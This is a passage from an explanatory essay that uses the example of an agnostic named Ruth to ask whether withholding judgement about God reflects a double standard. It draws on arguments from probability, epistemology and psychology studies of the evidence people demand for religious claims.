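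If Swinburne is right, the figure of 16 is much too high. If power, knowledge and goodness come as one package, there are only two even chances to multiply instead of four. Source physicalism is then only 4 times as probable as the omni-God, and the limit rises from 1/17 to 1/5. Even if the omni-God had all of source idealism's probability, he would only be as probable as source physicalism, so Swinburne would still need the evidence to favour God. He believes that it does, but Ostrowick (2017) argues in a thesis that even the appeal to simplicity cannot determine the prior probabilities that Swinburne needs.

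### Dividing up the possibilities

Le Poidevin and Draper both rely on the idea that we should give two claims equal probability if we have no reason to prefer either. But the probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If Ruth considers "a creator" and "no creator", each gets 50%. If she considers "one creator", "several creators" and "no creator", each gets 33%, so "no creator" has become less probable although she has learned nothing.

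The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a mathematical example. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and that is all we know about them. How probable is it that the next cube will have sides of 1 cm or less? Lengths up to 1 cm make up half of the possible lengths, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But a cube with 1 cm sides has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, and the possible volumes go up to 8, so the answer also seems to be 1/8. The description of the factory gives us no reason to use lengths rather than volumes.

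This is a serious problem for anyone who puts the probability of a creator at exactly 50%. It matters less for Draper, who needs only the ratio between his two theories. If somebody adds a third theory, such as that mind and matter have both always existed, source physicalism and source idealism each become less probable but can remain equal. The number 16 is easier to dispute, because it depends on treating each extra quality as an even chance, and somebody else might divide up the possible degrees of power or knowledge differently. But a believer who does this has to explain why a creator with every possible power deserves a large share of the probability when there are so many lesser powers a creator could have.

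Some philosophers propose using a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Ruth might be exactly 50% confident that a normal coin will land heads, because she knows that it is fair. If she has no idea how often a bent coin lands heads, it seems more honest to say that her confidence runs from 10% to 90%. Her confidence that there is a creator could also be a range. When evidence arrives, she applies Bayes' rule to every number in the range. If the evidence is nine times as probable with a creator as without one, her range of 10% to 90% becomes roughly 50% to 99%. If the claim is untestable, the range does not change.

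The choice of 10% and 90% is rather arbitrary. If Ruth avoided this by including every number between 0% and 100%, she could never learn anything. However strong the evidence for a creator was, some of her starting numbers would be so low that they stayed below 1%, and others would be above 99%, so her range would remain as wide as possible. An agnostic who wants to be open to evidence therefore has to rule out some extreme numbers at the start, and a critic can ask why she did not rule out more.

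### Why broad theism and the omni-God may deserve different verdicts

A person's range of confidence can be narrower for a specific claim than for an unspecific one. Suppose Ruth's confidence that some mind produced the universe runs from 10% to 90%. If the omni-God accounts for a sixteenth of that probability, her confidence in him should run only from about 0.6% to 5.6%. She can be undecided about whether some mind produced the universe and still think the omni-God very improbable. In *Default Agnosticism*, Jonbäck likewise takes Draper's argument to support agnosticism about an unspecific creator.

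Broad theism lies somewhere in between. It claims that a mind produced the universe, and adds that this mind did so intentionally and is the source of love and morality. If Ruth gave each of these two additions an even chance, broad theism would be a quarter as probable as a mind behind the universe, so her range would be 2.5% to 22.5%. She might think the additions much more likely than that, since a mind that produces a universe probably means to. But she cannot assume, as Le Poidevin does, that broad theism starts out as probable as its denial.

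Evidence can also justify different verdicts on the omni-God and on broad theism. Draper describes a creator who is as powerful and knowledgeable as the omni-God but cares more about beauty and a good story than about our welfare. They differ only in their motives, so he thinks they begin with the same probability. Good stories contain struggle and loss as well as happiness, so the world's mixture of good and evil is much more probable if the storyteller made it. If it is ten times as probable, and nothing else favours either creator, the odds of the omni-God against the storyteller are 1 to 10, and the omni-God's probability is at most 1/11. Most of the probability the omni-God loses in this comparison goes to another creator, so a person could learn a great deal about suffering and be no closer to denying that the universe had a maker. The evidence would also weaken broad theism if a being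 who put stories before people's welfare could not be the source of love and morality.

If a very low probability is enough for disbelief, the low-priors argument supports much of Ruth's critics' case about the God her neighbours worship, without relying on a comparison with Santa Claus. But if she withholds judgement only about whether some mind lies behind the universe, the argument gives her no reason to stop.

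## Whether high probability is enough for belief or disbelief

Suppose Ruth accepts Draper's argument that the omni-God is very improbable, and puts the probability at 3%. She is then 97% confident that there is no such God. Her critics will say that she no longer has an excuse for withholding judgement, since she believes there is milk in her fridge with only 95% confidence. Ruth might answer that she can think a claim very improbable without disbelieving it.

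### From confidence to belief

According to the Lockean thesis, named after the English philosopher John Locke, it is reasonable to believe a claim if and only if it is reasonable to be confident enough of it. If the threshold is 90%, Ruth can reasonably believe that there is milk and that there is no omni-God, but she cannot reasonably believe that it rained last night if a wet pavement has made her only 69% confident of it.

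Draper needs only part of this thesis. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he relies on the principle that if a person may reasonably be very confident of a claim, she may reasonably believe it. This leaves open whether belief is simply a high degree of confidence, and whether a person could ever reasonably believe something without being very confident of it. He uses the principle against strong agnosticism, the view that everybody ought to suspend judgement about the omni-God:

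1. It is very probable that there is no omni-God.
2. If that is very probable, it is reasonable to believe it.
3. So it is reasonable to believe that there is no omni-God (from 1 and 2).
4. If strong agnosticism is true, it is not reasonable to believe this.
5. So strong agnosticism is false (from 3 and 4).

Even if the argument succeeds, Ruth need not become an atheist, because Draper's principle only permits her to disbelieve in the omni-God. Archer, in *The Attitude of Agnosticism*, argues that the same evidence sometimes permits either belief or agnosticism, though Archer does not think it ever has to permit both belief and disbelief. Ruth and an atheist could then both be reasonable. Her critics can still ask why she uses the permission for the claim about milk but not for the claim about God.

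### A million lottery tickets

Draper's principle has an awkward consequence. Suppose a million people each buy one ticket in a lottery that exactly one of them will win. Each player's chance of losing is 999,999 in a million, so by Draper's principle it is reasonable to believe of each player that they will lose. But anyone who put all these beliefs together would conclude that nobody will win, which is false.

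The problem builds up gradually as the tickets are combined:

| Number of tickets | Probability that none of them will win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 500,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

With a threshold of 99%, it is reasonable to believe that a particular group of 10,000 tickets contains no winner, but adding one more ticket to the group makes that belief unreasonable. Raising the threshold does not help, because a bigger lottery causes the same problem at any threshold below 100%. Draper therefore has to accept that a person can reasonably believe each of many claims even when it would be unreasonable to believe all of them together.

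Oppy finds this unacceptable. In *Weak Agnosticism Defended*, he argues on behalf of the strong agnostic that we should think each ticket very unlikely to win without believing it will lose. The strong agnostic takes the same attitude to each possible creator, and to the three-headed hippogriff near Vega. If that is right, Ruth can be 97% confident there is no omni-God without disbelieving in him.

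Draper answers that fallible people should not expect all their beliefs to be true, even if each one is reasonable. The writer of a long and careful book, for example, may go on believing every claim in it until she finds out which ones are wrong. Draper admits that this will not persuade everybody. But Oppy's position would require Ruth to give up a great many of her everyday beliefs. She has thousands of them, some of which are surely false, and she could keep only those she could safely combine.

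Lottery tickets are still a peculiar case. Suppose Ruth reads in the newspaper that the local football team lost, and the newspaper misprints one result in 10,000. She will believe that the team lost. If she has a lottery ticket, she should be even more confident that it will lose, yet she may be reluctant to say she believes it will, and she won't throw it away before the draw. One explanation is that the newspaper would almost certainly have printed something different if the team had won, whereas her only evidence about the ticket is the number of tickets sold, which would be the same if hers were the winner.

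Perhaps a high probability is not enough for belief, and evidence like the newspaper report is required. Atheists have evidence of this kind if they are right that an omni-God would have made a world with less suffering. Draper's point that the omni-God is only one very specific possibility is more like counting tickets. Ruth's evidence about Santa Claus resembles the newspaper report, because her parents would not have needed to buy the presents if he had brought them. So if the argument from suffering does not persuade her, she could disbelieve in Santa Claus but say only that the omni-God is very unlikely. She would also have to say only that Draggy and the hippogriff are very unlikely. Most people would think that too cautious, but it would not be a double standard.

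### Suspending judgement without being 50% confident

An agnostic can decline to assign any probability to God's existence, even 50%. Evolving Thoughts' *On the suspension of belief and disbelief* (2011) quotes a seven-point scale by Richard Dawkins, which runs from certainty that there is a God to certainty that there is not, with the "completely impartial agnostic" in the middle at exactly 50%. But Dawkins thinks people who believe the question is unanswerable in principle should refuse to place themselves anywhere on the scale. He calls it a common error to conclude that a claim has a 50% chance of being true because nobody can find out whether it is.

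The philosopher Jane Friedman argued in 2013 that suspending judgement is not a degree of confidence. A lottery again shows why someone might think so. If you know only that a lottery has a million tickets, it seems reasonable to suspend judgement about whether ticket 417,306 will lose, although you are 99.9999% confident that it will. It also seems reasonable to suspend judgement about a ticket in a two-ticket lottery, where your confidence is 50%. A rule that people suspend judgement when their confidence is between, say, one third and two thirds would not cover the million-ticket lottery.

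*Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (del Rio, 2022) also sets out Friedman's argument against the reply that people can suspend judgement at any degree of confidence except 0 and 1. If you have no evidence about a table's length, it could have any of infinitely many exact lengths, and some of them must have a probability of exactly 0, like the points on Climenhaga's dartboard. Friedman thinks you may still suspend judgement about whether the table has any particular one of these lengths.

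del Rio finds it hard to see how anybody could be as sure as possible that the table is not exactly two metres long and yet be undecided about whether it is. Friedman's argument, on this view, runs together two ways of lacking evidence. Sophie has a ticket in an infinite lottery and knows that exactly one ticket will win. Philo has a mystery ticket. He does not know whether it is for a lottery or, if it is, how many tickets or winners there are. Philo can clearly suspend judgement about whether his ticket will win, but it is doubtful whether Sophie can, because she knows a good deal about the possibilities. In spite of this criticism, del Rio agrees with Friedman that no exact degree of confidence is the same thing as suspending judgement.

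When Ruth wonders whether some mind produced the universe, she is rather like Philo, since she has no list of the alternatives. In his argument about the omni-God, Draper tries to provide part of such a list. If he succeeds, Ruth can no longer defend her indecision about the omni-God by saying she has no idea how likely it is that this God exists.

### Is an agnostic still inquiring?

If suspending judgement is neither a degree of confidence nor a mere lack of belief, it could be an inquiring state of mind, as Friedman (2017) argues in *Why Suspend Judging?*. Someone in this state need not be looking for the answer at the moment, but like a curious person, she would like to know it and tends to notice anything relevant. Friedman points out that once you learn that Thomas Jefferson never had a Ferrari, it makes no sense to be curious about what colour it was or to suspend judgement about it.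 We should expect this if suspending judgement is a way of asking a question. The word "suspend" also suggests something unfinished, because officials suspend a football match when they mean to resume it and otherwise cancel it.

This seems a poor description of Ruth, who thinks nobody can know whether God exists. Archer (2019), in *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions*, objects that a person can be agnostic because her evidence is insufficient, and decide not to inquire because she thinks the answer can't be discovered. Friedman had considered a similar worry, noting that she may know she will never find out how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512 but can still be curious about it. Ruth could likewise wish she knew whether there is a God. Archer's objection is stronger for an agnostic who has stopped caring.

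Matthew McGrath describes someone who has to judge whether an employee should lose their job. Better evidence will arrive next week, and she is afraid of making up her mind too soon, so she makes herself incurious until then. McGrath thinks she is still suspending judgement. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, replies that if this person really lost all interest in the question, she would no longer have any attitude to it. This answer is consistent, but it means that many people who call themselves agnostics and never think about God are not suspending judgement.

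Archer also denies that everyone who inquires is agnostic. Ruth may believe there is milk in the fridge and still open it to make sure. Flamini similarly argues that people can inquire without being neutral, in what he calls "explorative disconfirmation inquiries". For Archer, agnosticism is a questioning attitude to a claim, and it is appropriate when a person has competently considered her evidence and that evidence establishes neither that the claim is true nor that it is false. This suits Ruth better than Friedman's account does, because it makes her agnosticism depend on her evidence rather than her curiosity. But it does not settle whether a probability of 97% is enough to establish that there is no omni-God.

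Other recent work suggests that "I withhold judgement" can mean several things. In *Being neutral*, McGrath distinguishes agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgement, and holds that only agnosticism is an attitude of the same general kind as belief. In *Committing to Indecision*, Wagner (2024) describes suspending judgement as the act of committing oneself to being undecided.

Flamini goes further in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance* (issue dated May 2024, published online January 2026), arguing that suspending judgement is a mental act compatible with belief. A judge, for example, might believe that the accused is guilty but refuse to rely on that belief until the defence has spoken. If Ruth withholds judgement in this sense, she may already disbelieve in the omni-God, and her critics have less reason to object than they thought.

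### When mistakes are costly

The Lockean thesis does not say how high the threshold is. One way to set it is to compare the value of believing something true with the cost of believing something false. Call the value T and the cost F, and suppose that suspending judgement gains and loses nothing. If a person's confidence is p, believing the claim is worth, on average:

p × T − (1 − p) × F

This is more than zero when p is greater than F / (T + F). If a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 90%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

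William James's case for believing when the question cannot be settled by evidence depends on a comparison of this kind. As Avnur (2020) explains in *What is Wrong with Agnostic Belief?*, James held that we want both to avoid error and to find the truth, and that we cannot use evidence to determine which aim matters more. James applied this to the religious claim that "the best things are the more eternal things" and that we are better off even now if we believe so.

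Suppose a true belief about God is three times as good as a false one is bad. The threshold for belief is then only 25%, so a person who is 50% confident that there is a God may believe it. But she is also 50% confident that there is no God, so she may believe that instead, though she may not believe both at once. An adventurous atheist can therefore use James's reasoning just as well as an adventurous believer can.

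Practical stakes matter in everyday cases too. Ruth is 97% confident that the biscuits in a packet contain no nuts, and she eats one without checking the label. Before offering one to a friend with a severe nut allergy, she checks. The danger may have raised the level of confidence she needs to believe the biscuits are safe, or she may still believe it but be unwilling to risk her friend's life on it.

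Archer thinks practical considerations can be reasons to be agnostic but never reasons to believe. The friend's allergy could justify Ruth in suspending judgement about whether the biscuits are safe, but a £1,000 reward for believing they are safe could not justify that belief. Archer was once an evangelical pastor in Trinidad and Tobago and lost that position, the church and many friends after publicly becoming agnostic. If the benefits of belonging to a religious community were reasons to keep believing, that sacrifice might have been a mistake. Archer acknowledges that this experience may have influenced the theory.

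Ruth could try to defend her different verdicts by saying that a mistake about God would be much worse than a mistake about Santa Claus. She would be applying the same rule to both, requiring more confidence when a mistake would do more harm. At 97% confidence, the formula permits her to disbelieve in the omni-God unless a mistake would be more than about 32 times as bad as being right would be good. Anyone who thinks eternal life is at stake may well believe a mistake would be that bad.

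However, suspending judgement may be no safer than disbelief. A God who punished people for not believing in him could punish Ruth as well as McGinn. *Weak Agnosticism Defended* adds that, whatever we choose to believe, some possible creators would reward us for it, some would punish us and others would not care. Ruth might say that by suspending judgement she at least keeps looking for the truth, but atheists can keep looking too. Hanson, for example, said what would change his mind.

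### Believing where there can be no evidence

James's religious claim may be one that no evidence could support or undermine. Avnur asks whether a person who thinks this about a claim may believe it anyway, and calls this an "agnostic belief". For example, Ruth's neighbour might believe in a God who gives us no evidence of himself in this life, while agreeing with Ruth that nobody can have evidence either way.

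Very few everyday claims qualify. Avnur does not know whether astronauts find their spacesuits comfortable, but that claim doesn't qualify because he could ask one. Russell's teapot doesn't qualify because we have background evidence against it. The claim that a fair die will land on six ten times in a row doesn't qualify either, because even before anyone rolls it we can calculate that the chance is about 1 in 60 million. A non-religious claim that might qualify is one about the position of a particle so far away that no information about it can reach us.

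One objection is that any belief without evidence is unjustified. Avnur replies that some philosophers already accept basic beliefs that need no evidence, and that the neighbour is not going against any evidence. The rule that she should not believe without evidence reflects a preference for avoiding error over finding the truth, and Avnur thinks a person who cares about accuracy could reasonably have a different preference.

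Avnur argues that the neighbour can coherently believe something she admits she has no evidence for, and compares this to wiggling your toes for no reason. You have no reason to do it but also no reason not to, so you are not acting against your own better judgement. She can sensibly say "I believe there is a God, but I might be wrong," although it would sound absurd for her to announce "There is a God, but I don't know that there is."

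Avnur allows agnostic belief only within limits. The neighbour should hold the belief tentatively, tell people that the evidence does not support it, and be careful about acting on it when other people might suffer. She should not draw confident conclusions about the world from it. For instance, she could hope for a life after death but should not advise a friend to refuse surgery because of it.

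This is a single rule that treats some religious claims differently from everyday ones. Ruth cannot use it to believe there is milk without looking, because she can look. Most believers cannot use it either, since they think God has revealed himself or answers prayers. And if we can estimate how improbable the omni-God is by counting the alternatives, as we can with ten sixes in a row, then belief in him goes against the evidence. The rule works best for belief in some unspecified reality beyond our own.

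Even beliefs about undetectable realities are not entirely harmless. Suppose ten people each believe in a different undetectable reality, at most one of which could exist, and each person is 80% sure. At least nine of them are wrong. Someone who cared about accuracy would have to be much less than 80% sure, and might then wonder whether she still had a belief.

Avnur's argument does not require Ruth to believe anything. If she and her neighbour agree that there can be no evidence, Avnur thinks their disagreement gives them no information about whether God exists. Ruth learns only that her neighbour is more adventurous about such questions than she is.

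## Whether people in fact use different standards for religious claims

Ruth might have a good rule for withholding judgement and still fail to follow it. To find out which standards people apply to religious claims, psychologists have mostly asked Americans how much evidence they would want, or which reasons for a belief they consider good.

### How many cures would be enough?

In 2017 the psychologists McPhetres and Zuckerman compared the evidence that religious and non-religious people ask for. *Science demands explanation, religion tolerates mystery* (Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo, 2020) reports that the religious participants accepted weaker evidence for a religious claim than for a scientific one, while the non-religious participants asked for about the same evidence for both.

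In *Religiosity Predicts Evidentiary Standards*, Emilio Lobato and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment with a preregistered plan. According to Dolan's *Religious people show a general tendency towards credulity compared to nonreligious people* (2019), each of the 703 participants read about a group trying to cure an illness with either a new medicine or prayer, and learned that one patient had recovered. Some participants then said how many more patients would have to recover before they could be certain that the treatment worked. Others said how many would have to stay ill before they could be certain that it did not.

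| | Cures needed to accept the claim | Failures needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Religious participants | Fewer for prayer than for medicine | About the same for both |
| Non-religious participants | About the same for both | Fewer for prayer than for medicine |

Atheists complain that Ruth is too slow to reject a religious claim. The non-religious participants showed the opposite tendency, giving up on prayer after fewer failures than on the medicine. This is closer to van Inwagen's suspicion that critics judge religion more strictly than other things. But they were stricter only about failures, since they did not require more cures from prayer than from the medicine before accepting that it worked.

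People can ask for different amounts of evidence while using the same standard, because they may start from different odds. Suppose two people will each call a treatment effective once they are 95% confident (odds of 19 to 1), and each cure they see doubles their odds. A person who starts at even odds needs to see five cures, while one who starts at 1 to 100 needs eleven. Liquin and colleagues think the original result fits this explanation, and that believers were already more confident in religious claims beforehand.

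But starting odds do not explain the whole table. If they did, believers who began with more confidence in prayer would also have wanted more failures before giving up on it, and non-religious people who doubted prayer would have wanted more cures before accepting it. The experiment found neither difference. Perhaps the differences were too small to detect, or perhaps people don't use anything like Bayes' rule when a researcher asks them for a number.

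Religious participants also tended to need less evidence to accept a claim and more to reject it than non-religious participants did, whether the claim was about prayer or medicine. *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior*, which is about politics, likewise cites earlier findings that non-religious people generally want more evidence. A person who is cautious about all claims does not have a double standard. Lobato told Dolan that the results do not show that either group has better standards, because believing quickly saves time and scepticism protects against falsehoods.

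Lobato also pointed out that the claims were fictitious and that the experiment covered only one kind of evidence, repeated trials. The second limitation matters a great deal for Ruth, because repeated trials can test whether prayer helps patients but not whether a God created the universe.

### Why is there a God?

Liquin and colleagues studied a different question, whether people want explanations in religion as much as they do in science. In their first study, 208 American adults read 70 "why" questions from the website Answers.com. About half rated how much each question needed an explanation, and the rest rated how good an answer "It's a mystery" would be. On a seven-point scale, the need for an explanation was rated 1.4 points lower for religious questions than for scientific ones, and "It's a mystery" was rated 1.8 points higher. Questions about philosophy and psychology fell in between,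 so religion was not the only subject that participants treated differently from science.

Perhaps people want an explanation only for what they think is true. Nobody who doubts that there is a hell will worry about why there is one. The third study dealt with this by matching beliefs within each person. It used 324 adults from fourteen relatively religious American states, each of whom agreed or strongly agreed with at least one scientific claim and one religious claim. They rated one question of each kind from 1 to 7:

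| | Science | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| The question demands an explanation | 5.32 | 4.36 |
| "It's a mystery" is a good answer | 1.86 | 3.23 |
| The answer is beyond human comprehension | 2.10 | 4.64 |
| Two people with different answers could both be right | 3.45 | 4.90 |
| People should try to answer it | 5.96 | 4.94 |

So the gap remained even when people believed both claims about equally firmly. But it was only a difference of degree, since participants still thought "It's a mystery" was a rather poor answer to a religious question. The participants were all American, and the religious questions were about Jewish and Christian beliefs.

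These ratings do not measure how much evidence people want before they believe something. One of the questions was "Why is there a God?", which is different from asking whether there is one. Ruth can be sure that her flatmate drinks a lot of milk without knowing why he does. Similarly, a believer can call God's existence a mystery and still think there is excellent evidence for it.

The ratings do show that many believers would not find it strange to hear Ruth say that nobody can know. People who agreed with a religious claim often judged the explanation to be beyond human comprehension, but still believed the claim. *Varieties of Ignorance* (Davoodi and Lombrozo, 2022) reports something similar from three experiments with 2,524 Americans, many of them Christians. People tended to express ignorance about science as "it's unknown to me" and ignorance about religion as "it's a mystery". They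 also saw ignorance as a greater threat to science than to religion.

Some believers even seem to find it reassuring that nobody can settle whether God exists. In an experiment by Friesen and colleagues, which Davoodi and Lombrozo describe, believers who read that nobody would ever prove or disprove God's existence reported stronger religious conviction than those who read that someone eventually would. Ruth treats the inability to settle the question as a reason to withhold judgement.

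### Which reasons count

People also accept different kinds of reasons for religious claims than for scientific ones. In the first of three studies in *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science* (Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo, 2023), 371 people from strongly evangelical states, 36% of them atheists or agnostics, rated nineteen possible reasons for accepting a claim from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). One group rated the reasons once for scientific claims and once for religious ones. They rated scientific evidence and consensus 0.44 points lower for religious claims, but scripture and religious authority 0.64 points higher, moral reasons 0.58 higher, and feelings in the heart or gut 0.48 higher. Whether a claim explained things well mattered about equally for both.

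Another group rated the reasons without any mention of science or religion, and their answers were close to those for science. So on average these people were not stricter about religion than about other subjects. For religion, they relied somewhat less on scientific evidence and accepted more reasons of other kinds. An obvious weakness, which Metz and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study recorded which reasons people approved of, not which had led them to their own beliefs.

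The second study found the same pattern for particular beliefs that a person held with equal confidence. The third found that the pattern can reverse among people who deny what most of their society accepts. The belief that there is no God was more like a belief about science, while dissenting beliefs about climate change and vaccination often resembled religious beliefs. Atheists and believers may therefore be doing rather different things when they answer whether God exists.

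### Is religious belief the same kind of belief?

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks people often use different standards for religious claims. *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* distinguishes factual belief from an attitude he calls religious credence. Ruth's belief that there is milk in the fridge is a factual belief. She would lose it if she saw an empty shelf, it guides her wherever she is, and she relies on it to work out other things, such as whether she can make pancakes. Religious credence responds much less to evidence and guides people mainly in religious settings. People also regard acting on it as virtuous. Van Leeuwen suggests it helps to show which group a person belongs to, and it would be a poor sign of loyalty if a little contrary evidence could remove it.

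Van Leeuwen has suggested that this theory also covers ideological beliefs, according to Levy (2017), a philosopher who rejects the theory. If so, Ruth's opinion about the death penalty might have more in common with her neighbour's faith than with her belief about the milk.

Some of the evidence for the theory comes from ordinary language. Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen searched a large collection of American English and found that people say "believe" far more often than "think" when they discuss religion. For example, people tend to say "I believe that God exists" but "I think that aspirin is not a cure". According to Metz and colleagues, the researchers then kept the claim the same and varied whether somebody held it for scientific or religious reasons. Participants still tended to choose "think" when the reasons were scientific and "believe" when they were religious. Other researchers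 found a similar distinction in several languages and cultures.

This is good evidence that ordinary people notice a difference, but weaker evidence that there are two kinds of attitude, because a single attitude can rest on different reasons. For example, Ruth might say "I know he's innocent" about a friend and "I've concluded he's innocent" about a stranger, yet expect both men to be at home rather than in prison.

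In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, Levy surveys a wide range of data and argues that whether a belief is religious does not correlate with how much it depends on its setting. As Van Leeuwen summarises the objection, both religious and factual beliefs shift according to how easily they come to mind and how intuitive they are. For example, a physics student may write in an exam that a table is mostly empty space, then think of it as completely solid when she puts down her coffee. Nobody would conclude from this that she does not believe what she wrote. Likewise, a Christian who forgets about God on a busy day may still have an ordinary factual belief that God exists.

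Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, also thinks that religious and factual beliefs differ in what they are about, not in the attitude people take. Van Leeuwen replies to critics of his book that a belief's content never settles which attitude a person has. On his view, some people hold religious doctrines as factual beliefs. It therefore matters how many do, and the review of *Religion as Make-Believe* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that he presents no systematic evidence about the proportions.

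If Van Leeuwen is right about Ruth's neighbour, she may be consistent when she demands evidence about milk but not about God. A mother might tell her son before his driving test that she believes in him, and also book him another lesson for the following week. If her words express support, the booking does not contradict them. We could still criticise her if she had told his employer that he would be able to drive on Monday, because that is a prediction. The neighbour likewise needs evidence if she uses her faith to predict what will happen.

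*Religious credences as hinges* (2025) offers another way to understand such an attitude. It compares religious credences with what some philosophers call hinges, the basic commitments that people take for granted when they inquire into anything else. The commentary argues that this should change how we judge whether religious credences are rational. We do not usually call people unreasonable for failing to test whether the world is more than five minutes old. Ruth and her neighbour would disagree about whether God's existence can be taken for granted in the same way.

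None of this excuses Ruth if she does have a double standard. She is asking whether there is a God as a matter of fact, just as she asks whether there is a Santa Claus, so a difference in attitude cannot justify a difference in standards. The difference in attitude could excuse her only if her agnosticism partly expressed loyalty or respect, for instance towards religious parents. It would then be misleading for her to defend her agnosticism by saying that nobody has proved anything.

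### What surveys reveal about agnostics

Most of these experiments compare religious people with non-religious people, or religious claims with scientific ones, and provide little evidence about agnostics. Bullivant, Farias and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence in *Understanding Unbelief*. They surveyed 5,285 people in Brazil, China, Denmark, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and counted people as agnostics if they said that they did not know whether God exists and that they thought nobody could find out, which is almost exactly Ruth's view.

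The survey asked people whether they felt confident that their beliefs about God's existence were right, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Agnostics tended to be the least confident group, with averages from −0.21 in Japan to 0.13 in the United Kingdom. Atheists were no more confident than the general public, and in Brazil and China they were notably less confident. In the United States, 65% of atheists agreed that they were confident, compared with 68% of the general population, so evidently not all atheists are as settled in their disbelief as McGinn.

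The agnostics' answers are hard to interpret. Ruth might disagree with the statement because she has no belief about whether God exists, or agree because she is confident that nobody can find out. An average near zero could also result from many people answering at each end of the scale.

The survey also covered ten other supernatural claims, including astrology, reincarnation, karma and life after death. On the whole, agnostics were slightly more likely than atheists to accept them. Only 10% of American agnostics rejected all ten, compared with 35% of American atheists. In China the figures were 2% and 8%. The other 90% of American agnostics did not necessarily believe in anything supernatural, because that group would include anyone who neither agreed nor disagreed with any of the ten claims. Such a person would not be applying a double standard, since she would be treating karma and reincarnation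 the same way she treats God.

Some agnostics may judge religious claims by a general rule about evidence. *The Beliefs of Nonbelievers*, which uses a survey of very secular Americans and the General Social Survey, argues that "atheist" and "agnostic" are more than negative labels and links them to positive beliefs, including what it calls "exclusive empiricism". Someone who thinks observation is our only source of knowledge has a rule that covers all claims, including those about God. However, people who call themselves agnostics may be unusual among agnostics. Bullivant and colleagues found that only 27% of the people they classed as agnostics in Brazil, and 2% in Japan, chose "agnostic" as the best label for themselves.

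None of these studies tests whether agnostics ask for more proof about God than about comparable claims. An experiment could test this by asking agnostics about God and about several non-religious claims that are equally hard to check, such as whether there is another universe that can never affect ours. Santa Claus would be a poor comparison, because people have so much evidence against him. The agnostics would say how probable they thought each claim was, whether they believed it, disbelieved it or withheld judgement, and what would change their minds. If they gave God and the other universe the same low probability but disbelieved only in the other universe, that would be some evidence of a double standard.

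The researchers would then have to ask why. An agnostic might say that a mistake about God would be worse, or that her evidence about God was of a different kind. The experiment could not show whether those were good reasons, nor whether she should start disbelieving in God or stop disbelieving in the other universe.
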